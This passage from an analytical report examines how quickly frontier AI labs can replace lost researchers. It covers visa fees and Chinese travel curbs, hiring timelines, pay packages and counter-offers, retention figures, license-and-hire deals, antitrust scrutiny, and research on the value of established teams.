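- **8 June 2026.** Judge Leo Sorokin, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled against it in a case brought by 20 states, as reported in CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). The fee soon returned temporarily while the government appealed.
- **24 July.** An appeals court refused to suspend Sorokin's order any longer. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then confirmed that it was not collecting the money, according to Foster LLP's *Update* (2026), but said it was considering further legal action.
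- **September.** Trump extended the fee to 21 September 2027 and ordered closer scrutiny of companies that hire foreign workers, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The court ruling still prevented the government from charging it, as Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, pointed out.
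- **Early October.** A federal judge in California also threw out the policies behind the fee. Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that the agencies had broken the rules for making new regulations.

The government is also trying to introduce a similar charge through the normal regulatory process, which could avoid the procedural fault that the California judge found. In August, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, and invited public comments for 30 days.

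The proposed charge would also reach more people than the 2025 fee. Foreign students who finish a doctorate at an American university and take a job at a lab usually count towards the limit, even though they are already in the country. The 2025 fee generally didn't apply to them, but the proposed charge would. Experienced researchers who already hold an H-1B could generally still change labs without incurring the charge.

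### Chinese travel restrictions

Travel restrictions have also made recruiting from China harder. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China had previously applied such controls mostly to executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some top academics. Some researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

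By late September the controls had extended to some families. The spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). This is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to the families of everyone under restriction. Most of these details come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

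A published regulation supports the same conclusion. Since 15 September, Chinese authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens break technology import and export rules and endanger China's industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the authorities can define such offences vaguely. He said outsiders would learn how broadly the rules apply only from actual cases.

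Because of these controls, an American lab cannot estimate how long a senior researcher in Beijing would take to start. The researcher might be unable to attend an interview abroad, let alone emigrate. The controls matter less for the many Chinese researchers who already live in the United States.

### A low and a high estimate

The table gives a fast and a slow case for one hire. In the fast case, a lab in California recruits a post-training researcher from a nearby competitor. In the slow case, it recruits a senior researcher from London who must serve a year of garden leave.

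| Stage | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to hire | 3 weeks | 16 weeks | Job-board figures: the 19-day median for post-training, and the 110 days after which a quarter of all posts were still open |
| Notice or garden leave | 2 weeks | 52 weeks | Fast: assumes customary American notice. Slow: the top of FutureSearch's range |
| Extra wait for a visa | None | None | Assumes that the first recruit can already work in the US, and that the second gets an O-1 during garden leave |
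| **Total** | **5 weeks** | **68 weeks** | |

The fast estimate is optimistic because it uses the date the advert closed as the date the contract was signed. If interviews and negotiations took another four weeks, the total would be nine weeks. The slow estimate could also be too low. If the recruit from London needed an H-1B and had just missed the lottery, the start delay would be about 78 weeks instead of 52, and the total would be 94 weeks.

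In the slow case, a lab would save only 16 of the 68 weeks even if it made an offer immediately. It would save far more by choosing an equally good candidate who already works in California.

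## How much can higher pay speed up hiring?

A lab that needs to hire quickly will often find its best candidates at a competitor. A large enough offer can win over a researcher who wasn't looking for a job, sometimes within days. But higher pay does little to shorten garden leave or visa delays, and it may prompt the researcher's current employer to make a counteroffer.

### What an offer contains

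An offer to a senior researcher usually combines a salary, a signing bonus and shares, and often includes yearly bonuses. American companies have to disclose base salaries when they sponsor H-1B workers. *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025) reports maximum base salaries from those filings of $530,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and $690,000 for research engineers at Anthropic. Shares are often worth much more than the salary. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee, a record for a technology start-up, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

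Suppose, hypothetically, that a lab offers a recruit $50 million over four years. The recruit would receive about a third of that in the first year if the shares vest evenly and their price stays the same.

| Part of the offer | Promised over four years | Received after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Signing bonus | $5 million | $5 million |
| Shares | $40 million | $10 million |
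| Yearly bonuses | $2.6 million | $0.65 million |
| **Total** | **$50 million** | **$16.25 million** |

If the share price halved, the recruit would receive $11.25 million in the first year. Some contracts also require recruits to repay the signing bonus if they leave early. A reported package is therefore often the maximum, which recruits receive only if they stay for years and the company does well.

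Faster vesting makes an offer easier to accept but gives researchers less reason to stay. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had offered researchers large awards they could turn into cash sooner than usual, sometimes within months. Shares in a young start-up are riskier because nobody knows when, or whether, the holder will be able to sell them.

Labs also promise recruits computing power. A researcher with a guaranteed share of the chips can test ideas without competing for computing time every week. The promise adds nothing to the payroll, but colleagues can't use those chips.

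### How a counter-offer works

Anyone who resigns gives up their unvested shares. If a rival approached the researcher in the example after a year, it would have to offer $30 million just to make up for the lost shares. The current employer can then grant more shares, which raises the amount a rival must offer.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports, based on conversations with seven senior engineers, that Meta offered people who had resigned extra shares to stay, worth between $400,000 and more than $1 million and vesting over three years. The offers above $1 million all went to engineers with an offer from Anthropic or OpenAI. One engineer wanted to leave so badly that they would have taken a pay cut to join Google. They showed Google what Meta would pay them to stay, Google raised its offer, and they left.

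A recruiting lab can try to prevent a counter-offer by setting a short deadline. The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* quotes an OpenAI blog post about "exploding offers" that expired within a few hours, some of which restricted recipients from discussing them. OpenAI was losing staff at the time, so it had reason to describe its rivals' methods unfavourably. But if the description is accurate, a lab with enough money can cut the final stage of negotiation from weeks to an afternoon.

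### Why one researcher can be worth so much

If a lab spends $5 billion a year on computing for research and training, a new researcher who finds ways to get the same results with 1% less computing is worth $50 million a year to it. The lab could pay this person $25 million a year and still be $25 million a year better off.

Speed alone is a weaker reason to pay that much. Suppose the lab could find someone equally good for $5 million a year by searching for another four months. Over four years, making the expensive hire immediately brings a net gain of $100 million, while waiting brings $165 million. The expensive hire is better only if finding the less expensive one would take more than about 21 months. A search that long is plausible for one of the 150 people Luan would trust with a giant computing budget, but not for most posts.

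The example depends heavily on the 1%. Colleagues might have found the same savings a few months later, and one person's contribution is hard to measure. Still, people in the industry reason similarly. 36氪's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese market, reports that a single full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or even more than 100 million (about $14 million), and that choosing the wrong method can waste far more than several researchers earn in a year.

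宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. On this view, the premium is for whichever skill is scarcest at the time, and it will disappear if the shortage moves elsewhere, even if the person's abilities haven't changed.

A lab can afford to double a few people's pay, because each raise adds very little to its total costs, but it can't afford to double everyone's. The Council of Economic Advisers reported in 2025 that labor made up about 29% to 49% of total costs at labs training frontier models, so doubling everyone's pay would raise total costs by the same percentage.

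Labor's share of the cost of a model may have changed since the council wrote about models that cost somewhat more than $100 million to train. Labs now spend far more on computing, but pay has also risen steeply. OpenAI's stock awards came to $4.4 billion in 2024, more than five times the previous year's total, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. At $1.5 million each, awards to the roughly 4,500 people OpenAI employed in early 2026 would cost about $6.8 billion a year. These totals include sales and office staff, so they don't show labor's current share, but they suggest labor is still a major expense.

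A very large offer can also lead existing staff to demand more. If the lab in the example pays a newcomer $25 million a year and 100 colleagues each get a raise of $1 million, the raises cost four times as much as the newcomer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

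### The bidding of 2025 and 2026

AI researchers were already expensive before the current boom. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts DeepMind's 2014 staff costs at about $345,000 per employee. By around 2023, pay packages for top software engineers had passed $700,000.

In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering far higher pay to staff a new superintelligence lab under Alexandr Wang, who had joined through Meta's deal with his company, Scale AI. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports packages of up to $300 million over four years.

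The best-known figure, a signing bonus of $100 million, is disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making such offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also said they were real, as 宁 recounts. Mann called the sum fairly cheap compared with the value a company creates. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a package can total $100 million with a much smaller signing bonus. All three men had an interest in how the offers looked.

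OpenAI responded quickly. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay and looking for other ways to reward the most valued employees. By the start of 2026 the company was offering more stock than its competitors and letting new employees' awards vest sooner.

Anthropic, which had refused to match Meta's pay, now pays the highest salaries in the industry, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*. Pay in China is generally lower, though reports disagree about the highest packages. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports packages of up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year for elite specialists, while 36Kr reports more than 100 million yuan for a handful of people at each company.

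### Andrew Tulloch

Andrew Tulloch's career illustrates that a lab may be willing to pay a lot for a researcher but gain little control by doing so. He worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023, and helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. He then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati.

In 2025 Meta tried to buy Thinking Machines, but Mira Murati, the startup's chief executive, turned it down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then reportedly tried to recruit Andrew Tulloch, one of the startup's co-founders. The Wall Street Journal reported that the package could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, or $250 million a year, if Tulloch earned every bonus and Meta's shares did exceptionally well. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch refused the offer.

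He joined Meta a few months later anyway, in October 2025. Neither side has disclosed the terms he accepted, so we can't say that Meta paid him $1.5 billion. It is also unclear why he changed his mind. Meta may have improved its terms, or he may have become less confident about his start-up.

Tulloch worked in TBD Lab, the small team under Wang at the centre of Meta's AI strategy. His departure was first reported on 9 September 2026, about eleven months after he joined, by Albergotti (2026) in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, which cited one unnamed source. Tulloch had reportedly waited until Meta launched its new AI assistant, Muse, on 8 September. He told colleagues he was leaving but not where he was going, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*.

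The Wall Street Journal reported the next day that he was joining Anthropic. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) describes his role there as making models more efficient to train and run. TNW noted that no outlet had reported why he left Meta.

For Meta, the hire was a partial success. Tulloch was an experienced researcher who already knew the company, and he stayed until it had launched an important product. But Meta had to fill his post again within a year, and a competitor benefited from what he knew.

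### How many accepted and how many stayed

Other researchers accepted Meta's offers quickly. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 hires in the first wave. In July 2025 Meta also recruited Ruoming Pang, the executive in charge of Apple's AI models (Gurman, 2025, *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree*). Five founding members of Thinking Machines moved to Meta in spring 2026. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Fortune that earlier departures from the company, in January, "have more to do with money than otherwise".

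Axios reported that some of Meta's recruits soon left, several of them for OpenAI. Google likewise lost Noam Shazeer within two years of bringing him back through a deal with his start-up, Character.AI. These well-known cases may not be typical, though, because recruits who stay seldom make the news.

SignalFire's retention figures give the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The table shows them alongside Zeki's figures for how many people joined for each one who left in research and advanced engineering.

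| Company | Still there after two years | Joiners per leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The retention figures in SignalFire (2025) predate Meta's biggest offers, so they can't show whether those offers worked. Meta laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023, which may have lowered its retention figure. Zeki's ratios of joiners to leavers measure growth as well as loyalty, because a lab that hires very fast will have a high ratio even if many people quit.

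Growth rates make it possible to roughly separate retention from hiring. Anthropic grew by 152% in a year and gained 22 people for each one it lost, which implies that it lost about 7% of the staff it started with. The same calculation gives 21% for OpenAI, which grew by 97%. SignalFire's figures imply annual losses of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. By both estimates, Anthropic retains its staff better.

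Anthropic did well while refusing to match Meta's offers, which counts against the view that the highest bidder wins. But its staff held shares in a fast-growing company that had talked of going public, so leaving might have cost them more than Meta was offering.

Figures for Meta's researchers conflict. People in AI, a data provider cited by 宁, counted 778 research scientists joining Meta in a year and 785 leaving. Zeki counted three joiners for every leaver in 2025, but it includes engineers as well as research scientists, and the periods may differ. If both are right, Meta was adding engineers while its research scientists left about as fast as it hired new ones.

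People in AI also gives Anthropic's researchers a median tenure of 0.8 years. A lab whose research staff grows by 150% a year will have a median tenure of about that length even if nobody leaves, so the figure doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's researchers leave quickly.

### What researchers want besides money

Axios reports that top researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what their lab builds, and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of cash-heavy offers from competitors and the appeal of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, but also because of low morale and frustration with Google's position. DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers, and Zeki's researchers suspect this made it less attractive to scientists.

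Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, disputed the idea that Google was losing its appeal. "We win our fair share of the top talent," he said in an interview quoted in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* (Albergotti, 2026). DeepMind's ratio of joiners to leavers supports his claim in terms of headcount.

Non-financial motives can slow hiring because a lab has to find out what a candidate wants. IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor holds daily meetings about some candidates and sets up a private chat channel for each important one. When its recruiters learned that one candidate had trained as a classical violinist, they bought him an unusual string instrument. Zuckerberg took soup to an OpenAI employee he wanted to hire, and OpenAI later began using soup in its own recruiting.

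Senior leaders can take much longer to persuade. 36氪 reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, needed eight months to recruit Wu Yonghui to lead the company's AI work. ByteDance was then the most generous employer in the Chinese market, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the delay.

Labs also have reason to be wary of recruits who come only for the money. A source told Axios that Amodei was worried about such people joining Anthropic. Someone who moves for a higher offer would presumably consider the next one too, and if they left, the lab would have to hire again.

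### Why bidding helps one lab more than the field

When a lab recruits from its rivals, it passes its vacancies on to them, and higher pay only speeds this up. If 50 of the field's 1,000 senior researchers left one lab for jobs outside AI, that lab could replace them within three months by doubling its pay, but the field would still have only 950 senior researchers. The other labs could then raise their own pay and move the vacancies again. The field's research capacity might fall further while recruits serve out garden leave and learn a new lab's systems.

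Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its foundation models, over the past year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. The pay an ordinary algorithm researcher in China would accept rose from about 1 million yuan to 2 million in a year. Yet one headhunter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in the country could lead a large pretraining project.

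Higher pay can't quickly increase the number of people who can lead large training runs, because people learn to lead them by working on them. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews estimated that only about a dozen Chinese companies could sustain heavy spending on pretraining. Doubling researchers' pay doesn't create more large training runs, and it leaves each company with less money for computing.

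Researchers who move between labs bring some benefit to the field because they take their knowledge with them. Zhou Chang worked on multimodal pretraining at Alibaba before joining ByteDance in 2024, and 36氪 credits him with helping ByteDance make rapid progress on the work behind its video model, Seedance. Some candidates reveal their team's methods during job interviews. A lab that loses people to a competitor may therefore fall behind while the industry as a whole moves faster. The industry doesn't get this benefit when researchers leave it.

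High pay should also attract newcomers over time. Research and engineering hiring in the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022, according to Zeki. SignalFire (2026) found that AI and machine-learning engineers' share of engineering jobs had grown by 39% since ChatGPT's release. But it also found that twelve large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, which leaves fewer jobs where newcomers can learn the work. Even a graduate hired today would need three or four years to reach the front of the field, by Luan's estimate.

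## Can a lab buy a whole team instead?

Instead of recruiting replacements one by one, a lab that has lost thirty researchers can pay for a start-up's team through an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. Since 2024 the biggest technology companies have often used a version called a license-and-hire deal, in which the buyer hires the key staff and licenses the technology without buying the company.

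These deals can bring in a team within days. But acquired employees are more likely than ordinary recruits to leave in the first year, and very few independent teams could train a frontier model.

### How the two kinds of deal work

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes over the whole company:

1. The buyer agrees a price with the start-up and signs a contract to buy its shares.
2. Both companies notify the US government if the deal is large enough. Regulators review most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026).
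3. The companies wait for up to 30 days, as the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires, or longer if regulators ask for more information.
4. The buyer pays the shareholders, who include investors, founders and any employees with shares. It then owns the technology, employs the staff and takes on the start-up's debts and legal disputes.

In a license-and-hire deal, the people move and the company stays behind:

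1. The buyer and the founders choose which employees will move.
2. Those employees resign together, and the buyer hires them immediately.
3. The buyer pays the start-up for a license to its technology. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can still use the technology and license it to others.
4. The start-up uses much or all of the money to pay its investors, and carries on with whoever is left.

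*When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) recounts how Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with Inflection, a chatbot start-up co-founded by Mustafa Suleyman. Nearly all of Inflection's 70 employees followed Suleyman to Microsoft, which paid $620 million for a license and another $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay its investors, appointed new leaders and began selling its technology to businesses.

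Neither company notified regulators. The filing rules cover purchases of voting shares or assets, and the companies acted as if hiring people and licensing software did not count as either. Speed is the main business reason for such deals, according to a panellist in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and labor markets*. Another panellist said the buyer also avoids the start-up's liabilities and any parts of the business it doesn't want.

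A license-and-hire deal probably also removes garden leave or a non-compete, the longest delay in hiring a single researcher. The old employer has agreed to the deal and been paid, so it has little reason to enforce either one.

The money reaches fewer people than in an ordinary acquisition. Fridman reports that investors in the start-up Adept only got their money back, while Accel, an early investor in Scale AI, expected to receive $2.5 billion. Employees the buyer doesn't want can end up with worthless shares in a company that has lost its leaders.

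### Prices and closing times

SpaceX and AMD made ordinary acquisitions. Meta bought a large non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive. The other deals in the table combined hiring with a license.

| Buyer and start-up | Date | Reported price | People who moved | Time to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all of 70 | Immediate |
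| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed | Founders and nearly two-thirds of staff | No merger wait |
| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders and 30 employees | No merger wait |
| Amazon, Covariant | August 2024 | $380 million | Founders and about a quarter of staff | No merger wait |
| Meta, Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Chief executive and some top technical staff | No merger wait |
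| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive and several key staff | No merger wait |
| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Chief executive and top engineers | No merger wait |
| SpaceX, Cursor | June 2026 | $60 billion | Whole company | 59 days |
| Nvidia, Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Job offers to 109 employees | No merger wait |
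| Google, Mechanize | August 2026 | More than $1.5 billion | Some of about 35 | About five weeks from first reports of talks |
| AMD, World Labs | September 2026 | $8.2 billion | Whole company | 49 days |

Fridman gives the terms of the deals up to July 2025, except the exact size of Meta's investment, which comes from The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026).

The two ordinary acquisitions closed fairly quickly. SpaceX had signed its contract for Cursor by 16 June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*), and the merger took effect on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). The chipmaker AMD announced its purchase of World Labs on 28 September (terms in gen-ai.news, 2026, *AMD is acquiring AI company World Labs in a deal*) and completed it on 16 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *AMD Completes World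 Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*).

A license-and-hire deal therefore saves about two months when regulators don't object. Both routes are faster than ordinary recruitment. Hiring 70 people would take nearly 12 weeks at the rate of six researchers a week estimated earlier for OpenAI, and most of them would not have worked together before.

These figures do not include the time spent negotiating. SpaceX announced in April that it could either buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to AP's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). The deal closed nearly four months later. Google's talks with Mechanize, which trains AI agents to write software, became public in early August. One of Mechanize's co-founders joined DeepMind that month, and the deal was complete by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*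 (2026).

A slow buyer also risks losing the team to a faster rival. OpenAI tried to buy the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025 at a valuation of $3 billion. After the attempt failed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and several colleagues. Mohan now runs Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, according to Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026).

The price per person has risen steeply. Microsoft paid about $9 million for each Inflection employee, and Google paid about $84 million for each person from Character.AI. If all 109 employees of Poolside, which builds coding models, accept, Nvidia will have paid about $55 million for each. Google's deal with Mechanize comes to at least $43 million per person, based on the headcount in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). These sums include the technology, so they overstate what the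 buyers paid for the people alone. But the researchers' own pay is extra, because most of the money goes to investors. Poolside, for instance, plans to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026).

Most of these deals would not have helped a lab that had lost its pretraining team. Groq designs chips, Scale AI supplies training data, Covariant works on robots, and Windsurf and Cursor are best known for coding tools. The exceptions are Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Poolside, which trained their own language models.

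### How regulators have responded

American regulators have investigated these deals and issued warnings, but they have let the teams move. According to Fridman, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 and had published no findings by May 2026.

The warnings became sharper in 2026. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in January that the agency was examining whether companies used such deals to get around merger review, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Several senators wrote to regulators in February, calling the deals "de facto mergers". In March an FTC official warned that companies could be breaking the law by not filing, according to Kowarski (2026), in *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*. ("Reverse acqui-hire"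 is the lawyers' name for a license-and-hire deal.)

The Justice Department has gone further and is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The inquiry began soon after the companies announced the deal. According to 许超's *规避反垄断审查？英伟达被美司法部调查*, which summarises the New York Times report, the inquiry could lead to a fine, but the department isn't expected to undo the deal and may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

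A fine might not deter a large company. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle a case in which the FTC accused them of using an elaborate structure to avoid filing. The penalty was less than 0.1% of the $6 billion Canon had paid for the business.

Fridman argues that regulators can already demand filings, because a buyer that hires a start-up's core team acquires its know-how, which is an asset under the 1976 law. It is hard to decide when hiring becomes a merger. A lab that recruits three friends from the same start-up is competing for workers in the normal way, which raises pay. Fridman suggests that regulators consider the price, the number of people who move and whether the buyer takes over the start-up's old business.

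If regulators adopted this approach, the waiting period would usually delay a lab by about a month. If regulators raised concerns, the deal could take much longer or collapse, since most companies drop or restructure deals at that point. Buying the whole company already carries this risk. The Justice Department is reportedly investigating Nvidia's $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Tom's Hardware, *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*).

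Rules elsewhere may tighten too. Torys reports that the European Commission is encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires to it even when the deals fall below the usual review thresholds.

### What an established team is worth

The main argument for buying a team is that its members already know how to work together. They know whose judgement to trust on which question, and they have settled many of the disagreements that a new group would still be having.

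The value of this is hard to measure because people who keep working together differ from those who stop. For example, a pair of researchers may separate because their work was going badly. *Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) avoids this problem by studying partnerships that ended when one partner died.

Researchers used American patent and tax records to identify 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents by the year of the death. They then compared what happened to the 14,150 co-inventors who had lost a partner and the 13,350 who had not.

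Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors were earning about 4% less than the comparison group and producing 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations from later patents. If partners were easy to replace, these gaps should have closed as the survivors found new ones.

Jaravel and colleagues also tested other explanations, such as the death disrupting the whole company. Coworkers who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor didn't suffer in the same way. The loss was larger for people who had worked more closely with the inventor. It was much smaller when the researchers left out patents the pair had produced together, so most of it came from joint work that could no longer happen.

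They also found that a partnership becomes more valuable with experience. The data fitted better with partners learning to collaborate over several projects than with some pairs simply suiting each other from the start. This suggests that a lab can't fully reproduce an established team by hiring compatible strangers, because they would still need time working together.

Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied a situation closer to an acqui-hire. When American companies went bankrupt, inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents afterward. But those who moved to a new employer together became more productive.

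Neither study covers AI researchers, and a patent is a poor measure of work on a frontier model. The 15% is the effect of losing just one partner. Someone who joins a lab alone loses all of their old partners, which could have a larger effect, although they can still ask former colleagues for advice.

### Why acquired employees leave

Workers whose company is sold usually have no say in who their new employer is, whereas ordinary recruits choose theirs after several interviews. Kim (2019) argues in *Predictable Exodus* that acquired workers are therefore a worse fit for their new employers and more likely to leave.

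His figures support this. Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why* that 33% of acquired workers left in the first year after an acquisition, compared with 12% of ordinary recruits with similar skills and experience. Kim explains in Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition* that the study used US Census Bureau data from 1990 to 2011 on 3,700 start-up acquisitions, 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million ordinary recruits.

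People who leave may also become competitors. Kim gives the example of Hybritech, a biotechnology company bought by the drug maker Eli Lilly. Hybritech's former employees later started several companies that competed with Lilly.

A rough calculation can combine Kim's figures with the 15% from the co-inventor study. A lab that bought a team of 100 would have 67 of them left after a year, while a lab that hired 100 individuals would have 88. If those individuals each produced 15% less because they were new to one another, the 88 would do the work of about 75 team members, so the lab would do slightly better by hiring individually. Buying the team would be better only if strangers produced at least 24% less. The calculation ignores the months it would take to find 100 individuals, and avoiding that delay is the main reason to buy a team.

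Kim's data may also overstate the risk in license-and-hire deals. Employees can refuse the job offers, although the alternative may be to stay at a company that has just lost its leaders. The offers can also include large share awards that vest over several years, which many workers in Kim's data probably didn't get.

The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap between acquired workers and ordinary recruits when the founders stayed with the team, employees had been at the start-up for longer, or the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. Most of the AI deals meet the first condition because the founders were the people the buyer wanted most. Nvidia's deal with Poolside is an exception because Poolside's three founders are staying behind. Keeping the start-up separate doesn't suit a lab that has lost researchers, because a separate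 unit can't easily fill gaps in existing teams.

Cursor's employees also began leaving before the sale was complete. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026), citing The Information, reports that 45 had left since April, though the company was hiring fast enough to keep growing.

### Noam Shazeer's return to Google and second departure

Noam Shazeer's career shows what a buyer can gain from an acqui-hire and how soon it can lose that gain. At Google he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. He left in 2021, frustrated that the company wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters.

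Google brought Shazeer back in August 2024. It paid Character.AI $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive license and hired the founders along with 30 of their employees. He became a co-leader of Gemini. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026).

Shazeer had stayed at Google for about 22 months. Google paid $2.7 billion, or more than $120 million for each of those months, though it also got the license, his co-founder and 30 other people, and Shazeer helped lead Gemini while Google was catching up with OpenAI. But the deal couldn't stop him from leaving, and OpenAI recruited him without having to buy a company. Most of Google's money had gone to Character.AI's shareholders, not into an incentive for him to stay.

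### Which teams are left to buy

FutureSearch has examined six independent labs with senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Four of them (Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop) together have 15 to 20 such people. Reflection AI has about 320 employees, but FutureSearch could confirm only a few such researchers there, including its co-founders Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind. AMI Labs has perhaps one or two.

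Some of the six probably could not train a frontier model. Luan says a project needs several of the field's roughly 150 top experts and many other strong researchers. Discovery Loop has the top experts, but it had hired only 43 people when it raised $1.2 billion in December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, which cites the Financial Times. Reflection has enough people for a large project but few confirmed senior researchers from the leading labs. A reasonable guess is that fewer than six teams outside the large companies could train a frontier model, and a buyer might need to combine two of them to replace a full pretraining group.

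Discovery Loop's team would cost about $2.4 billion at the price per person that Nvidia offered for Poolside's staff, or about $3.6 billion at the price Google paid for Character.AI's. Reflection's 320 employees would cost nearly $18 billion at Poolside's rate. The real prices could be higher, since investors who have just put in $1.2 billion will want a large profit. The largest technology companies could afford any of these sums, but they would be a serious expense for a lab that still depends on outside investors.

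The founders also have to agree. Mira Murati turned down Meta's offer for Thinking Machines, and Jeff Dean and his co-founders, who gave up senior jobs at Google only in August, may not want a deal so soon. If the founders refuse, a buyer can recruit their staff one by one, as Meta and OpenAI both did with Thinking Machines, but this is much slower than a single deal.

License-and-hire deals may reduce the number of new teams that form. Fridman warns that engineers will be less willing to join a start-up if its founders might leave without them, and that investors may hesitate for the same reason. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion suggests that investors will still back famous founders, at least. New teams will probably keep forming as senior people leave the large labs, but they take time to develop. Google lost Shazeer three years before it bought back the team he had built.

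## How long do new hires take to become productive?

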